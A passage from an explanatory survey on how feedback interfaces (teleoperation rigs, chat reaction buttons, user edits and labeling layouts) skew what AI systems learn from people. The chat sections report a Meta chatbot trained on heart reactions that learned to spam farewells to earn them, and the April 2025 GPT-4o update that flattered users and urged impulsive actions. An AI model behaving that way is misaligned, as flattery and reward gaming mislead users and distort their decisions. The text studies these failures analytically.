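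The recording system itself can easily distort such a comparison. Cameras track the handheld gripper and add a slight jitter to its recorded path, so Moon and colleagues round small movements. Without the rounding, the model could treat the absence of jitter in slow robot data as a sign of fast handheld motion, and the predicted speedup rose from 1.28 to 1.56.

They then trained policies on the retimed DROID data and tested them on 120 simulated tasks. The tasks had time limits, so a faster robot could succeed more often just by finishing in time. A fair comparison is therefore between policies at similar speeds.

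| Policy | Speed relative to the original | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | 1.0 | 46.2% |
| Original timing, sped up uniformly | 1.9 | 53.3% |
| Retimed to the handheld pace | 2.0 | 57.7% |
| Original timing, sped up uniformly | 2.5 | 53.0% |
| Retimed to the handheld pace | 2.4 | 60.8% |

At the higher speed, the retimed policy also moved with 52% less jerk (abrupt change in acceleration). A third baseline was trained only on the fastest DROID episodes, which were 1.5 times as fast as the average. It ran 1.07 times as fast as the original policy and succeeded no more often.

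On a real robot, a retimed policy stacked three cups in 3.5 seconds, compared with 6.0 for the original timing, and each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. But all the cup demonstrations came from a handheld gripper, and the fast pace came from the quickest quarter of them, so this result provides little evidence about teleoperation. A test on two other tasks did transfer the pace between devices. The retimed policy put both bananas in place in all 30 trials, compared with 22 for the original, and moved about twice as many bananas per hour.

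### Slow because of the rig, or slow out of care

The speed of a recorded demonstration depends on both the speed the person wants and the rig. If the recorded speed is the wanted speed multiplied by a factor for the rig, recordings from one rig reveal only the product, just as comparisons alone reveal only β multiplied by the reward gap. Adding recordings from a second rig reveals the ratio of the two rigs' factors, provided that people want the same speed on both.

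Suppose people carry an empty cup at 10 cm per second with a joystick and 20 with a handheld gripper, but carry a full cup at 5 cm per second with either. The joystick then slows people down only when the cup is empty. Anyone who assumes that slow movement is unintended would speed up the full cup most and spill it.

Operators do slow down on purpose. *VOLT* (2026) describes experts as demonstrating slowly and cautiously to avoid mistakes. It divides each demonstration into segments that the robot can speed up and segments, such as grasping and insertion, where it should keep the operator's speed. This preserves care when the type of action shows that care is needed, but it also preserves any slowness that the rig caused during a grasp. An operator who slows down because the screen doesn't show how far away the cup is is being careful, but would need less care with a better view.

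*SpeedTuning* (2026) learns the movements from demonstrations and the speed by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task, so it doesn't try to infer what the operator wanted. This keeps the caution needed to complete the task, but if the operator slowed down to avoid startling a child nearby, the robot could learn to speed past the child and still earn full reward.

Moon and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle every case either. The bracketed term in their formula leaves out the images, so if only the images show which cups are full, their method would probably speed up the handling of full cups along with empty ones. The two datasets also had different operators and tasks. People using a handheld gripper have no robot arm to crash, so they may move less cautiously than they would want a robot to.

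### What the operator sees

A rig also shapes demonstrations through its display. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), people used hand tracking to make a five-fingered robot hand put a simulated mug in a box. Eighteen novices, six in each condition, saw either the hand's real shape, 11 colored points on its fingers and joints, or the same points with only those on the thumb and index finger colored. The points hid less of the scene, and the colored ones brightened near the mug. Four experts saw the real shape. Each person made 100 attempts, 2,200 in all.

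The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each condition, repeating this with five different samples. One type of policy received a 3D scan of the scene, which always contained the real hand, along with the hand's joint positions. The other received the points on the hand and two points on the mug.

| What novices saw | Successful demonstrations out of 600 | Policy success with the 3D scan | Policy success with the points |
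|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 320 | 48% | 56% |
| All points colored | 352 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger colored | 441 | 46% | 57% |

A policy succeeds here if it places the mug within 400 steps. The display that helped novices most produced the weakest novice data for one type of policy and, narrowly, the strongest for the other. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that people rely on the cues they see, so their movements can seem inconsistent in data that lacks those cues. The learner may then lack information that the person had, whereas with evaluators the problem is that the person sees less than what happened.

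The evidence for this explanation is limited. Each condition had only six people, so individual differences could account for much of the gap in successful demonstrations, and the researchers did not test the gap statistically. The two policies also processed their inputs differently. The most reliable result is that, with the thumb-and-index data, switching from the scan to the points improved the policy in all five samples, by an average of 11 percentage points. The same switch made almost no difference on average with the data in which all points were colored.

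### Motions the rig cannot express

Some motions are easy for the robot but impossible for the operator to demonstrate, such as turning the wrist through several full revolutions. Someone unscrewing a cap by teleoperation has to twist, let go, turn back and grip again, and a policy trained on the demonstration would copy all of these steps.

In *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025, revised 2026), van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues let the operator trigger programmed routines, called *teleoperation augmentation primitives*, by voice, menu or button during the demonstration. Besides unscrewing, the operator can use them to lock the gripper's orientation, move the gripper to a preset viewpoint, or store its current pose for later use. In the choice formula, these primitives add options that the operator would otherwise have lacked.

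The system records the press as well as the motion, so the data include a direct record of what the operator wanted done, separate from how the arm did it. Each training example has seven numbers for the arm and gripper, plus one number per routine that is +1 around the time of the routine and −1 otherwise. The policy learns to predict all of them. When its prediction for a routine rises above zero, that routine takes control until it finishes, and then the policy resumes.

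To test this in simulation, the researchers inserted routines into existing human demonstrations and kept those in which the task still succeeded. They trained one policy on the original recordings, one on the new motions without the presses, and one on both. Each success rate covers 1,500 attempts.

| Task | Original recordings | New motions only | New motions and presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading a nut onto a peg | 37.2% | 29.7% | 53.1% |
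| Putting a mug in a drawer | 20.3% | 24.3% | 32.3% |

On the peg task, the new motions alone made the policy worse, because it had to imitate the routine using only the wrist camera, without the position information the routine relied on.

On a real robot, the policy that triggered the unscrewing routine removed and placed the cap in 14 of 21 trials, while the policy that copied the recorded motion succeeded in 8. The second policy often lifted the cap too early because a closed cap looks nearly the same as one turned once. On two other tasks, the policies differed by only one or two successes. Both policies learned from demonstrations made with the routines, so these trials measure the value of recording when the operator triggered a routine, not how much the routines helped the operator. Someone also has to program each routine in advance. In simulation, the policy sometimes triggered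 a routine at the wrong moment, such as when the gripper was empty.

### What a faster rig changes

*ALOHA Lightning* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which people hold two robot arms by handles and move them directly, while motors cancel the arms' weight. The researchers compared it with *puppeteering*, in which the operator moves a second pair of arms and the robot's arms follow.

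| Task | Policy from puppeteering | Same policy, skipping every other action | Policy from ALOHA Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking cups | 75% in 8.8 s | 50% in 5.6 s | 90% in 4.0 s |
| Inserting a battery | 55% in 17.9 s | 30% in 10.3 s | 85% in 5.7 s |
| Clearing a table | 90% in 16.1 s | 85% in 9.3 s | 100% in 6.8 s |

Operators recorded the ALOHA Lightning data against a timer of a few seconds per task, so part of the speed reflects what the researchers asked for. A separate test is better evidence about the rig. Seven people with little or no teleoperation experience tried to insert the battery as quickly as possible with each system, and they were up to three times as fast with ALOHA Lightning.

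With ALOHA Lightning, operators could also toss a ball from one arm and catch it with the other, which they could not do by puppeteering. A policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded half the time. A learner with only the puppeteering data would have no examples of throwing and could wrongly conclude that people prefer to hand things over.

But holding the robot introduces a new artifact, because the operator's hands appear in the camera images and are missing when the robot works alone. Yao and colleagues black out the areas around the hands, both in training and in use. On the battery task, this raised success from 75% to 85%. Using an image generator to paint over the hands lowered it to 65%, possibly because the arms' shadows remained. The black patches hide details that the policy could have used.

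Hand guidance can lose information about force too. In Li, Cui and Sadigh's experiments, one person demonstrated three tasks with hand guidance, a virtual reality controller and a SpaceMouse. Hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but worse ones for pressing the pump on a hand sanitizer bottle. The system recorded where the arm went but not how hard the person pushed, and sending the arm to the same position doesn't reproduce the push.

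For any feature of a demonstration, a designer can ask whether it would remain with a different rig. Repeatedly regripping a cap would disappear if the operator could turn the robot's wrist freely, while slowing down with a full cup should remain. Comparing two rigs can miss a limitation they share. A teleoperated gripper and a handheld one may both lead people to pick up a mug by its rim, though they would use the handle if they could use their fingers. And if the second rig comes with different people or a timer, a feature may disappear because the demonstrators wanted something else.

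## Thumbs buttons and edits in chat products

Unlike robot operators, who know they are teaching a machine, most people who use a chat product are trying to get something done. Its developers learn from what these people do along the way, such as clicking thumbs-up under an answer or editing a draft before sending it. This feedback costs little to collect, and it comes from the people the product is for, whose priorities may differ from those of paid labelers. But few people give it, and which signals they give depends heavily on how much effort each one takes.

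### What a press leaves out

A thumbs-up doesn't record a reason, just as a single thumbs-down button doesn't record which of four possible complaints a person had. People may press thumbs-up because the code ran, because the answer took their side in an argument, or because they want to say thanks. It doesn't record strength either, so an answer that helped someone a great deal counts the same as one that was fine. People usually press it before they know how the advice will turn out, so it can't record later regret.

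Meta has described what happened when it trained a model on such a button. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

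Users gave hearts mostly in a few kinds of conversation, including companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often used them to end a chat warmly. The classifier's labels did not distinguish hearts for good answers from hearts that meant goodbye. When the model was trained too hard to earn hearts, it repeatedly produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Because users often pressed the heart at the end of a chat, the training rewarded the model for ending chats, although users had not asked it to end them more often.

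Han and colleagues tested three versions of the model on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, and the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Compared with the version with no weight on hearts, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions.

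Han and colleagues offer evidence on whether the extra hearts meant that people were more satisfied. A user whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful or enthusiastic people might both press hearts and come back, whatever the chatbot wrote.

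The classifier's average scores for ten earlier models also had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those models received from users. This is good reason to trust the classifier to predict hearts, but it doesn't show that hearts measure what people want. Meta hadn't trained any of those ten models to earn hearts, so the correlation might not hold for a model that has learned to ask for hearts by saying goodbye. Han and colleagues do not claim to measure true satisfaction, and they warn that the classifier, used alone, would give too much weight to positive tone.

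### Who presses, and what silence means

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues labeled a message 1 if it received a heart and 0 otherwise, and raised the share of hearted messages in the training data to 10% to give the classifier enough examples to learn from. The 0 label therefore includes messages that users disliked, messages they liked but didn't react to, and messages shown to users who didn't know the heart existed.

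When users press the heart this rarely, the absence of a press is almost no evidence about whether they liked a response. Suppose 70% of users like a response, only those users ever press the heart, and they press it on 0.1% of all messages. Learning that a user did not press it then lowers the probability that they liked the response from 70% to 69.97%.

The labels are still accurate as a record of presses. The trouble starts when a developer uses the predicted chance of a press as a measure of satisfaction. If only satisfied users press, the chance of a heart is

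$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{satisfied}) \times P(\text{press} \mid \text{satisfied})$$

Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with an answer about a spreadsheet formula, but only one in 2,000 of those satisfied users presses the heart button. Suppose 60% are satisfied with an affectionate farewell, and one in 100 of them presses it. The formula answer gets a heart 0.045% of the time and the farewell 0.6% of the time, so the farewell scores about 13 times as high even though fewer users were satisfied with it. Button data show only the product of the satisfaction rate and the rate at which satisfied users press the button.

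The heart classifier sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Some of those people were displeased, so the low scores partly reflect what they wanted. But a user who accepted the refusal without comment got the same label as one who resented it. Han and colleagues tried removing such cases with a safety filter, found that it barely helped, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

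The people who press the buttons are also self-selected. Anthropic, which has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its Claude chatbot, points out that people who give feedback may not be typical users and tend to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad. Pressing either button shares the full text of the conversation with the company anonymously, which may well discourage people who have been discussing something private.

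Selection can produce a trend in ratings about a topic even if conversations about that topic stay the same. Suppose that in one month, 900 ratings come from people whose code failed and 100 from people discussing their relationships. If a better model cuts the first group to 400 and the second group doesn't change, the share of ratings about relationships doubles from 10% to 20%.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who's in Charge?* when they analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The rate of such conversations rose during the year, and they suggest one possible reason is that basic failures prompted fewer of the ratings. A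 change in topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within the topics where disempowerment potential was most common. But the people who rated conversations on those topics may have changed too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chat product going wrong after training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had decided something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the earlier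 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

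A small increase in one weight can remove such a check. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 points. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes.

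An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It also describes thumbs data as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, whereas the later post describes a reward based on that data as an addition. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI used the data differently for earlier models.

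The update passed most of the checks before its release. It scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results from users over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

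The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they measured thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not they reflect what people want. OpenAI's only warning came from the expert testers.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and planned to let volunteers try some updates and comment before release. In the first post, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either post that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

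### Did users want agreement?

Users in this episode may have wanted a more agreeable assistant, in which case the thumbs ratings reflected their wishes correctly. Or they may have clicked thumbs-up because the flattery felt pleasant at the time, but would have rejected it on reflection. The ratings gave OpenAI a false picture of what its users wanted only if the second explanation is right.

Some evidence favors the first reading. Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Users took an active part in these conversations. They asked questions like "am I wrong?", requested complete scripts for personal messages, and seldom objected to what they got. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to someone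 else's judgment.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many users wanted GPT-4o restored after newer models replaced it, and that they found its successor, GPT-5, cold or distant. They praised GPT-4o for its nuance, empathy and consistency, and OpenAI had long since withdrawn the April update. These users could want a warm assistant and still dislike one that agrees with everything.

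The second reading has some support from what happened after people acted on the advice. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent others, often partners or relatives, messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many immediately expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Anthropic reports that the share of thumbs-up was below average in conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that was not their own.

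This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis covered single conversations, so it could detect regret only if users came back to the same chat and expressed it. Someone who has just written that the chatbot ruined their relationship is likely to press thumbs-down, so the method partly selects for low ratings. People who were happy with the message they sent had less reason to return. The shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues don't have this problem. In them, ratings of one assistant fell once people learned whether their purchases met their needs, but the experiments tested false claims about products, not flattery.

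Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning users to a more agreeable or a franker model, recording their thumbs at the time, and asking them again weeks later. The agreeable model's lead should last if users wanted agreement, and shrink or reverse if the button recorded a passing reaction. Researchers could also show people both models' answers to their original question, since a thumb under one answer doesn't show what they would have thought of the other.

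Waiting would not always be enough. In the one exception Anthropic found to the fall in ratings, users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them continued to rate their conversations favorably. A person who still believes that their neighbors are spying on them will probably be just as grateful to the chatbot a month later. To learn what these users would want if they were better informed, researchers would have to give them accurate information before asking again.

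The answer probably differs between people and between requests. Someone whose dog has just died may want comfort, then an hour later want criticism of a business plan. OpenAI's posts include no thumbs rates and no follow-up with the users who gave the ratings, so the episode is consistent with either reading. The rollback doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI's published principles discourage sycophancy, which gave the company reason to withdraw the update even if users liked it.

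### Three ways to learn from an edit

When someone edits a draft, they show where it fell short and what they wanted instead, and they have a good reason to edit it properly because they need the result. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from the task (x), the assistant's draft (y) and the user's edited version (y′).

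The simplest way to learn from edits is to train the model π to imitate them by maximizing the average of log π(y′ | x), where y′ is the edited response to prompt x. This treats all of y′ as an example of what the user wants, even if they fixed only the worst sentence.

Another way is to treat the edit as a preference for the edited version y′ over the draft y. A method such as DPO can then train the model on these pairs. This only requires y′ to be better than y, not good in itself.

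The third way treats the amount of editing as a quantity to minimize. A common measure is the *Levenshtein distance*, here the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The learner fits a model that predicts the amount of editing for any draft, then trains the assistant to write drafts for which the prediction is low.

Suppose an assistant drafts a five-sentence email, and the user deletes "I hope this finds you well" and leaves the rest. The three methods treat the other four sentences differently.

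| Method | Text left untouched in an edited draft | A draft left entirely alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copy y′ | Something to imitate | A perfect example |
| Prefer y′ to y | Mostly cancels out, because both versions contain it | No information, because the two versions are identical |
| Penalize edit distance | Adds no cost | The best possible score |

When DPO compares a response with its edited version, the text before the first change cancels exactly, because a language model's probability for each word depends only on the words before it, and both versions are the same up to that point. Unchanged text after the first change cancels only approximately, because the words before it differ between the two versions.

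Copying and edit distance both count an untouched draft as a success. But a user may leave a draft alone because it was good or just good enough, because they never read it properly, or because they pasted it into another program and fixed it there. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticize an earlier test of edit learning because its simulated users edited a draft only if it was unsatisfactory. A draft that met 65% of a user's preferences could therefore look the same as one that met all of them.

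Edit distance also measures how many words changed, not how much the change mattered. Removing "not" from a sentence about drug doses changes one word, while turning a list into a paragraph may change dozens. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a language model write two haiku and one plain sentence about hot dogs. The haiku were 17 edits apart, but one was only 16 edits from the plain sentence. In their own set of writing tasks, edit distance had a correlation of −0.11 with how well the learner had identified the user's preferences. A score based on another language model's judgment of whether the text followed those preferences had a correlation of 0.73.

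### The balance equation

To analyze the three methods, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how edits relate to what users want. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user who receives draft y for task x turns it into y′. They write π⋆ for the ideal assistant, which keeps the expected amount of editing low without moving too far from the original model. The *balance equation* is

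$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

If users change "Dear Dr. Novak" to "Hi Jana" four times as often as they make the reverse change, the ideal assistant should write "Hi Jana" four times as often as "Dear Dr. Novak". The equation plays a role for edits like that of the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons. Misra and colleagues show that if the equation holds, pairs of drafts and edits follow Bradley-Terry, and the gap between two texts' scores is the difference in how much editing they would need on average. This justifies training on edits with DPO.

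They also assume that for any draft, the user has at least probability γ of turning it into the best response. Under the two assumptions, one round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the original model and the ideal one. Copying trains the model to write like the edited texts, so if γ is 0.3, as much as 70% of the original gap can remain, however many edits the model learns from. DPO has no such limit, but it needs drafts and edits that cover the relevant alternatives. Learning from the amount of editing works best when a simple rule predicts how much editing a draft will need.

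Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on summaries and emails. A language model simulated the user and edited each draft to fit hidden preferences such as "brief" or "second person narrative". Thorough editors applied every preference for a text, and partial editors applied a random subset. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, each model wrote 200 drafts for a thorough editor. The table gives the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

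| Training method | Summaries, trained on thorough editors | Summaries, trained on partial editors | Emails, trained on thorough editors | Emails, trained on partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edit (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copy and prefer at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

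As predicted, copying worked better when the editors were thorough. Training on thorough editors nearly halved the editing of summaries, but training on partial ones hardly helped. DPO was better than copying in both cases with partial editors. With thorough editors, DPO made summaries worse than no training did, possibly because the DPO models tended to repeat themselves. The researchers trimmed the repetition, but this only partly fixed the problem.

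The last method tries the three trained models on the user and increasingly relies on the one whose output needs the least editing. Misra and colleagues recommend it because its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159, the lowest of the methods they compared. Copying and preferring at once was nearly tied, with a largest shortfall of 0.161. They did not test learning from cost, which was hard to implement in the form they had analyzed.

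Language models simulated the editors in these experiments, and Misra and colleagues leave a human study to future work. This matters particularly for the balance equation, because simulated editors can imitate what people prefer but don't experience the fatigue people get from typing.

### When deleting is easier than writing

Suppose a user likes 200-word and 100-word drafts equally on average, but wants 30% of the long drafts to be shorter and 30% of the short ones to be longer. They always make the cuts, which take a few seconds, but they add another hundred words only one time in six because that takes several minutes. They therefore cut 30% of long drafts and extend 5% of short ones.

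The balance equation gives 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so the ideal assistant should write the short version six times as often as the long one. The user has no such preference, and the ratio comes entirely from the difference in effort.

All three ways of learning lead to this mistake. DPO, with its scaling parameter set to 1, would train the assistant to write the short version 86% of the time, even if it originally wrote long drafts nine times out of ten. If it originally wrote equal numbers of each, copying would raise the share of short drafts to 62.5%. If the developers then collected edits of the new drafts and trained again, the share would rise to 71%, and with further rounds it would approach the same 86%. The cost method also favors short drafts, because they need an average of 5 word changes and long ones need 30.

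Collecting more edits from the same user would not correct the ratio. A designer who knew that the user made only one in six of the additions they wanted could multiply the 5% by six to get the true figure. But the log contains only the edits people made, so the designer cannot use it to separate how often people wanted a change from how often the change seemed worth the effort.

Length is only one example. Swapping an adjective is quicker than reorganizing a report, so a learner may conclude that people care about word choice and are content with the structure. People also can't add a point they don't know is missing, so the omission looks acceptable.

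Misra and colleagues do give an example in which the balance equation holds, but its assumptions rule out this problem. Every change takes the same effort, however large it is, and the assistant's draft doesn't affect how likely the user is to end up with each possible final text. Real editors don't meet either condition, because large changes take more work and people tend to keep much of the draft.

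### Drafts that anchor their editors

An assistant's draft can shape the text that a learner then treats as what the user wants, as an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues shows. A language model played a user who wanted an encyclopedia article about hot dogs summarized in a style for young children. The assistant had wrongly inferred that this user liked a question-and-answer format, so it wrote its draft under headings such as "What is a hot dog?"

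The simulated user rejected the draft and edited it, calling hot dogs a "yummy snack" and using simpler words throughout, but kept all four questions. When the researchers asked the same model to write the summary from scratch for the same preference, it produced two short paragraphs with no questions. The question format in the edited version was therefore an interface artifact, carried over from the draft.

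None of the three methods would correct the error in this case. An assistant trained to copy the edit would learn to use the question format again. With DPO, the questions would largely cancel out because they appear in both versions, so the assistant would learn to use simpler words but not to drop the format. Edit distance would add little or no penalty for questions that the user barely changed. If a learner checked its original guess against the edited text, the four questions there might well increase its confidence that the user likes them.

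This is one example with a simulated user, so it doesn't show how often people keep formatting they don't want. People might delete an odd heading more readily than a language model would, or they might keep more of a draft because rewriting takes them more effort.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed editing from their own test. The user and the assistant complete the task separately, and the assistant then compares the two texts. Its mistakes can't affect the user's writing, and it can learn from the comparison even when its draft would have been acceptable. But people use a writing assistant to avoid writing the text themselves, so a product that relied on this method would have to ask them for samples or find things they had written without help. Those samples might differ from edited drafts in other ways too, since people may write the messages they care about most themselves and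 leave routine ones to the assistant.

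## Screen layouts, rating scales and rubrics in labeling

Paid labelers, unlike most users of a chat product, answer a developer's questions on a form the developer designed. Researchers can measure how the form influences answers by showing the same items on several versions of it and assigning people to the versions at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the form caused the difference.

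### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) named the effect and traced it from the labels to the models trained on them. They asked 917 people on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and each person labeled up to 50 tweets in one of five layouts. Three people labeled each tweet in each layout.

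| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen with both labels and "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

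The highest rate of hate speech was a quarter higher than the lowest, although the tweets and definitions were the same. The single screen produced the lowest rate of both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout. They tested the classifiers on labels from all five layouts, using an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label. Accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

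The single-screen labels produced the least accurate classifier for offensive language, and its predictions differed the most from those of the other four offensive-language classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it agreed with the other four at 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. All five learned from different groups of people, so differences between labelers can't easily explain why only one was an outlier. For hate speech, no layout produced a similar outlier.

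The layout used to label the test set also affected classifiers' scores. Classifiers did no better on test labels from the layout used for their training labels than on others, but some test sets were harder for every classifier. On the single-screen test labels, classifiers scored below average for offensive language and highest for hate speech. Changing the test layout could therefore raise or lower a model's measured accuracy even if the model stayed the same.

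### Order, fatigue and least effort

Kern and colleagues offer several explanations for these differences and acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between them. People who want to finish quickly often settle for the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call *satisficing*. Hate speech was listed first on the single screen, so someone who ticked one box and moved on would tend to leave "offensive" blank. This could explain the low rate of offensive language on that screen, but not the low rate of hate speech.

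Another possible explanation is *distinction bias*. People who see two categories side by side may focus on the difference between them and choose one where they would otherwise have marked both, which would lower both rates. The instructions may have encouraged this by defining offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, although they also gave an example of a tweet that was both.

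Fatigue could explain part of the gap between the last two layouts. People labeled tweets as offensive 4.6 percentage points less often when that question came in the second pass instead of the first, and as hate speech 1.7 points less often. But by the second pass they had already judged every tweet once, so the order of the questions might have had the same effect on labelers who weren't tired.

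The two-screen layouts alternate between the questions, which should spread fatigue evenly. In these layouts, hate speech labels were still 1.4 points less common when the hate speech question came second, while offensive language labels were about equally common in either position. Order therefore seems to matter a little for hate speech, even without a difference in fatigue.

Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth layout, a single screen with the labels in reverse order. If satisficing were the main cause, reversing the list would probably have moved the shortfall from offensive language toward hate speech. They also suggest recording response times and mouse movements, which could show whether people were hurrying.

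No formula can yet correct for the effect of a screen layout. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, splitting the screen lowered the rate of offensive-language labels from 40.0% to 35.4% when the hate speech question came first, but in the later experiment the same change raised it from 51.6% to 58.8%. Random assignment shows that layout affects the labels, but not which layout comes closest to what people think of a tweet.

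### Language models as labelers

Developers increasingly ask language models to do this kind of labeling. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, found that the form mattered more for language models than for human labelers, even though a model does not get bored after 50 tweets.

Seven language models labeled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied in whether the prompt asked about both labels together (in either order) or separately, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it asked for a confidence score. Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design.

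When nothing changed between runs, the labels were very consistent, with a median agreement of 0.91 on a similar scale. When the design changed but the model stayed the same, median agreement fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. A developer who only repeated one prompt would have seen stable labels and missed this range.

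To compare models with people, Reiter and colleagues left out the designs that asked for confidence, because the forms given to people never asked for it. Across the remaining designs, the share of tweets that models labeled as offensive language had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 across layouts for people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is only approximate because the designs and layouts differed. Only the models were shown six tweets at once, which lowered the average share they labeled as offensive language by 5.9 points.

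Ordinary error margins leave out this variation. For the rate of offensive language, the standard deviations were 0.75 points from the choice of tweets, 0.36 from repeated runs, 5.60 from the task design and 3.25 from the choice of model. Assuming that these sources are independent, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.36^2 + 5.60^2 + 3.25^2} \approx 12.8 \text{ points}$$

The usual margin, which counts only the choice of tweets, is about 1.5 points. Labeling more tweets would shrink only the 0.75.

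Testing a form on people does not show how a model will respond to it. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the rate at which people labeled tweets offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' average rate. That rate rose by 2.7 points when the prompt asked about offensive language first, and by only 1.1 points when it asked about hate speech first, as the human screen did. Neither increase is statistically significant once the analysis allows the effect to differ between models. Putting six tweets in a prompt also affected models differently, raising the rate of hate speech labels for three and lowering it for four.

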